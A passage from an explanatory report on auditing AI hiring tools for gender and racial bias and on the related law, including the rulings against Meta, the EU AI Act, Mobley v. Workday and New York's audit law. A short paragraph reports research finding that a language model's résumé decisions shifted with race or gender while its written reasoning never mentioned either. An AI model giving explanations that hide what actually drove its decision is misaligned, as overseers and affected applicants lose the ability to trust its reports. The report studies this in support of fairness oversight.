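These figures pool different occupations, so here too a ratio below 1 doesn't prove bias. Kaya and Bogers also compared people within job categories. Women were still less likely than men to be contacted in 85% of the 87 categories, with a ratio of 0.59 for electricians and 0.87 for nurses and midwives. These comparisons don't adjust for individual qualifications.

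The share of candidates who responded positively was very slightly higher when the list was more balanced, although the relationship was almost too weak to matter.

Experiments are less encouraging about human review. In the experiment described in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Kyra Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), people followed a biased AI up to 90% of the time, but chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI advice or unbiased advice. Kaya and Bogers also cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when using a high-quality AI, apparently because they stopped paying attention. In another experiment they cite, balancing the list of candidates by gender removed reviewers' bias in some professions but not in others, where people had strong preferences.

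The difference may arise because Jobindex's recruiters could search for people whom the AI had missed. The most balanced group came from those searches. A reviewer who only approves or rejects the AI's suggestions can't add a good candidate whom the AI left out. An employer that relies on human review can test it by planting a few biased recommendations and counting how many the reviewers overturn.

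### Monitoring after release

A system can pass an audit and become biased later, so an employer needs to record the date, the vacancy, the candidate's score and place in the list, and what the recruiter did for each decision. At Jobindex, the women-to-men ratio for vacancies where recruiters used the AI list was 0.734 among candidates they saw, 0.783 among those they clicked on and 0.854 among those they contacted. A log of final decisions alone would omit the earlier stages. The employer also needs to record the exact versions of the model, the prompt and any software that hides names.

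Checking the results also requires knowing the candidates' gender and race. Jobindex stopped asking new users for their gender in 2021, so Kaya and Bogers had to infer it from first names. Their method was correct about 99% of the time when it gave an answer. First names are a much less reliable guide to race, so it is better to ask candidates for their race.

A model's written explanations are a poor substitute for these records. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and found no mention of either in its reasoning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated way to find details that significantly change a model's decisions but rarely appear in its reasoning.

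Some changes make an earlier audit unreliable, so the employer needs to repeat the paired audit before putting them into use.

| Change | Reason to test again |
|---|---|
| A new model | Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names and GPT-4o-mini favoured Black ones |
| New text about the employer, or a stricter standard | Either could bring back a racial gap in Karvonen and Marks' tests |
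| A different answer format | Asking for reasoning removed a gap of 6 to 9 points in some of those tests |
| Fine-tuning | Tripathy and Buckmann deliberately made a model biased by training fewer than 6,000 numbers in one layer |
| Software that hides names | GPT-4o refused many of the edited résumés |
| A new type of job or style of job ad | Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that the wording of an ad could reverse a racial gap |

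Results can also drift when the software stays the same. Jobindex never retrained its model during the study, but the ratio for the AI's top candidates rose by about 0.002 a month, or nearly 0.06 over the whole period, perhaps because the people in the database changed. This drift was towards balance, but it could as easily go the other way, so live results need regular checks.

Most employers can detect only large problems with monthly checks. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, an impact ratio of 0.8. An employer would need about 390 applicants of each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, which would take nearly eight months with 50 women applying each month. A paired audit can test a language model on that many invented applicants in an afternoon, but only live records include real applicants and what recruiters did with the model's advice.

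## Meeting legal duties on discrimination and data quality

The records an employer uses to monitor a hiring system can also be used as evidence in legal disputes. A rejected applicant may sue the employer or the software vendor, an equality body may investigate a platform, and a regulator may ask a developer for its files. Most of these disputes are about how the system affected people, and the complainant rarely has to show what data the system was trained on. The EU AI Act is the main exception, because it regulates training data directly.

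### Discrimination by treatment and by effect

Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as sex or race. A tool that took points off women's scores would be an example. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means using a practice that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage. A tool that rejected everyone with a career break would probably reject more women, even though it did not use gender.

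The US Supreme Court developed the idea of indirect discrimination in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. As *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) explains, the Court prohibited practices that exclude Black workers, whatever the employer's intentions, unless the employer can show a link to job performance. The ruling later influenced EU law.

EU law permits direct discrimination only in narrow cases, such as a women's clothing brand hiring only women as models. But an employer accused of indirect discrimination can argue that the practice was an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. In a US disparate impact case, the applicant must first show that a particular practice caused a disparity. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the applicant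 can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

It isn't always clear whether using a proxy is direct or indirect discrimination. Parviainen (2024), in *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment*, draws on the EU Court of Justice's decisions on features inextricably linked to a protected characteristic. Pregnancy is the standard example, and the court treats refusing to hire someone because they are pregnant as direct sex discrimination. By that reasoning, marking down graduates of women's colleges would probably be direct discrimination, while marking down career breaks would more likely be indirect.

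A gap between men's and women's selection rates has the same effect on the women whatever its cause, and the employer must justify it in every case. *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (2025), a Dutch article on discrimination and data protection law, concludes that an organisation is responsible even if it didn't realise that its AI system was discriminating indirectly. Buying the software from a supplier does little to change this, since the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights holds the employer responsible when recruitment software discriminates.

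The cause of a disparity between groups can still matter to the defence. If a tool's scores predict past recruiters' biased decisions, that is poor evidence that the tool measures anything the job requires. If retraining on different records would give equally accurate predictions with a smaller disparity, an applicant in the US could present the retrained model as a less discriminatory alternative.

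Even the effect is hard to prove for someone who sees only their own rejection. EU law helps by shifting the burden of proof to the other side once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. For gender, this rule is in Article 19 of Directive 2006/54, which Luetz (2026) lists alongside Articles 2 and 14 in training material for lawyers. Parviainen still counts applicants' inability to meet their part of the burden as one of two main obstacles to claims of direct discrimination by algorithms. Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is* (2026) describes a similar problem in the US, where employees allege that Meta used discriminatory AI tools to choose whom to lay off.

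### Limits of the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978. An employer that passes it with a ratio of 0.81 can still lose in court. EU law has no equivalent fixed threshold.

A tool can fail the four-fifths rule by chance when a group is small, or pass it despite a real gap between large groups. If a tool selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the impact ratio is 0.84, which passes. But the z-score for the difference is above 11, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap. Under the 1978 guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small.

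An employer also can't excuse a biased screening stage by hiring fairly later. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and nearly 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The employer then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and under 14% of the white candidates. The Supreme Court held that this final result was no defence, because the law protects each person whom the test excluded. Employers therefore have a legal reason to keep figures for each stage of hiring.

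### The Dutch and French decisions on Facebook

Two European equality bodies have applied these rules to job advertising, using the tests in which Global Witness bought job ads and recorded who saw them. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled first, on 18 February 2025. It found that Meta Platforms Ireland, which runs Facebook in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender when it showed job ads to Dutch users.

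According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the complainants, the Institute reasoned that showing job ads is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta had its own duty not to discriminate, separate from the duties of the employers who bought the ads. The Institute found that Global Witness's results were enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. It also held that Meta had a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm was stereotyping users and to counteract this, and that Meta had not shown that it did so.

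Training data is secondary in this reasoning. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, the concern was that an algorithm that learns from clicks can build a biased profile of a user and reinforce stereotypes if nobody monitors it. The complainants did not have to obtain the click records or retrain the model. Once they had shown that the audience was skewed, it was Meta that needed evidence about how its system worked.

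The finding of indirect discrimination is a little surprising, because Meta had acknowledged that gender could be an input. According to MediaLaws, the Institute treated ad delivery as a seemingly neutral practice that affects one gender more. This was the more lenient classification, since it allowed Meta to argue that the practice was justified.

Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, brought the case with Global Witness. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Bureau, gave more details in an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. The tests also found that some age groups saw certain ads more often, but the Institute did not find age discrimination. Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Bannor suspects that race also affects who sees the ads, but the tests could measure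 only gender and age.

The decision is not legally binding. Dotto reports that a court would have to consider it if the case went further, and that Meta declined to comment. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer who did not represent the complainants, told CNN that the decision could lead to fines from the data protection regulator or orders to change the algorithm.

France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Acting on a complaint from Global Witness and two French organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, it found that the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" (quoted in HCAMag). It too classed this as indirect discrimination.

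The Défenseur des droits, France's rights watchdog, recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make the display of job ads non-discriminatory. According to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, the companies had three months to report what they were doing, though HCAMag describes this as a deadline for making the changes. The watchdog can publicise a refusal to comply but can't impose a fine. Meta said, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options."

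A year later, Bannor called the Dutch decision a precedent but did not mention any fine, court order or change to the algorithm in either country. Campaigners have also complained that Meta adjusted its delivery of job ads in the US without doing the same elsewhere. The US adjustment could weaken an argument that the current system is necessary, although tests by Imana and colleagues suggest that it does little for ads with an employment label.

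### Data quality under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses of AI (Annex III) includes recruitment systems that target job ads, filter applications or evaluate candidates. It does not expressly include job boards that suggest vacancies to workers or chatbots that give career advice. Whether these count as high-risk may depend on what the provider designed them to do.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the provider's training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The Act sets no numerical test for "sufficiently". The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, which partly settles which reference population to choose. For a tool that screens applicants, the natural choice is the people likely to apply, not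 the employer's current staff.

Meeting this requirement would not guarantee fair results. In the earlier example of civil engineers, a model trained on records that matched the workforce exactly still learned to prefer men. Article 10 partly addresses this problem by also requiring providers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, including those that arise when a system's output influences its later input. Providers must take suitable steps to prevent and reduce such biases, and must record where the data came from and what is missing from it.

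Providers of hiring systems generally assess their own compliance, so no outside body has to approve the data before sale. They must keep technical documentation that authorities can demand, and breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Employers must assign people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell candidates that they are using it. An employer that controls the input data must also make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative.

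These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act shortly before then through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force and that the duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027. Employment systems are among those affected, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the delay postpones important safeguards. Discrimination and data protection law still apply in the meantime, as the rulings against Meta show.

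The delay does not appear to have come with a weaker representativeness requirement. The legislative tracking service BILL's summary of the amendments lists changes to paragraphs 1, 5 and 6 of Article 10 but none to paragraph 3, which contains the requirement. The summary seems to follow the amendments as first proposed, so providers should check the consolidated text.

The more important change concerns sensitive data. Checking for racial bias requires data on race, but EU data protection law generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin. The original Article 10(5) made an exception for correcting bias in high-risk systems. A new Article 4a replaces it, and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the exception now also covers providers and deployers of other AI systems, subject to strict safeguards.

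The processing has to be strictly necessary. DLA Piper adds that a company can use the exception only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. The original version also required companies to restrict access to the data, avoid passing it to others and delete it once they had corrected the bias. EDRi argues that the new rules weaken or complicate the safeguards for this kind of data. The exception matters less for a gender audit because data protection law does not class gender as sensitive data, but the company still needs an ordinary legal basis for using it.

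### Mobley v. Workday

In the most closely watched US case, Derek Mobley sued the hiring software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports his claim that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers control their own hiring decisions.

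Workday's first defence was that it wasn't the employer. In July 2024 the federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the company could be liable as the employers' agent if its software rejected applicants for them. She let the disparate impact claims proceed but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

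In June 2026 the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*; Hill, 2026, *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit*). The claims now include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called this "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of every other state and country instead (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

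So far, the case has established that a seller of hiring software can't avoid a discrimination claim simply because its customers make the job offers. None of these rulings found that Workday's software was biased. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and considers whether the conduct they describe would be illegal. The provisional decision on the age claim let other people join, but it didn't settle whether the software had harmed them.

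### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain hiring tools for bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The fine is $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

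For a tool that selects or rejects people, the auditor calculates the usual impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the formula is:

impact ratio = group's scoring rate / scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

The scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Auditors calculate this rate by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

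A ratio based on the median can miss a large gap near the top of the list. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are above the median. The published ratio would be 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the women's selection rate is a quarter of the men's.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help someone sue under other laws. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, which are central to Mobley's case. Auditors can also exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data. They can combine records from several employers, and pooling can conceal adverse impact, as it did in the pymetrics data.

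Many systems fall outside the law. It applies only when a tool's output is the sole or most heavily weighted factor in a decision, or can overrule other factors, and the employer usually judges whether this is so. It also covers only people who have applied for a specific job or promotion, so it doesn't reach ad delivery or software that searches a database for people to contact. Enforcement has been light. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported at least 17 potential violations in a review of 32 companies. The city's own review of the same companies had found one.

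### Weaker federal enforcement and new state rules

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints of job discrimination, then told its staff to close pending complaints that relied only on disparate impact. The order did not repeal the law, so applicants can still bring these cases themselves, as Mobley has, but without the agency's investigators.

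Since October 2025, California regulations have spelled out how the state's employment discrimination law applies to automated hiring systems, including those that aim job ads at particular groups. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years. A court can consider whether an employer tested its system for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that found a gap and ignored it could therefore have a weaker defense.

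Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The legislature later postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 and continued to debate narrower versions. Many summaries describe the 2024 version, so employers in Colorado should check the text currently in force.

### Corrections that use gender or race

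A company that finds a bias may break the law by correcting it in the wrong way. Most effective corrections use gender or race at some stage, and the legal risk probably depends on which stage. The ratings in this table are judgements based on general discrimination law, since courts have decided few cases about these techniques.

| Correction | Where gender or race enters | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names or the gender field | Nowhere | Low, but proxies may leave an unlawful effect |
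| Comparing results by group | In the audit only | Low in the US; EU rules restrict the use of race data |
| Reweighting or relabelling records before training | In building the model, but not in scoring an applicant | Unsettled |
| Bonus points, separate cut-offs or re-ranking by group | In the decision about each applicant | High |

The main US authority is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave firefighters a promotion test, saw that white candidates had done much better than Black candidates, and threw out the results for fear of a disparate impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment of the people who had passed. To discard results for this reason, an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A low impact ratio isn't enough on its own, because the test might still be job-related with no better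 alternative available.

The Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. This gives developers a reasonable argument for correcting training data before a tool goes into use, whereas reordering a list after seeing the scores looks much more like what New Haven did. The argument is weaker for reweighting meant to equalise hiring rates regardless of qualifications, because an opponent could call that a quota built into the model.

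In the EU, the exception for positive action is narrow. The *Marschall* ruling allowed a preference between equally qualified candidates, but in *Abrahamsson* (2000) the Court of Justice rejected a Swedish rule that could give a professorship to a less qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex. Correcting a discriminatory system, however, is not necessarily positive action. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights told Breeze, a dating app, that it was allowed, and in fact required, to adjust its algorithm to prevent racial discrimination. A hiring tool raises a harder problem, because favouring one applicant usually means rejecting another.

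Employers also need to consider discrimination against men and white applicants, since several recent language models favour women or Black candidates. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof. An employer that tells one of these models to favour women, on the assumption that hiring software is biased against them, could be creating evidence for a disparate treatment claim. Testing the tool first would show whether there was a bias to correct, and the dated results would help the employer explain its decision later.
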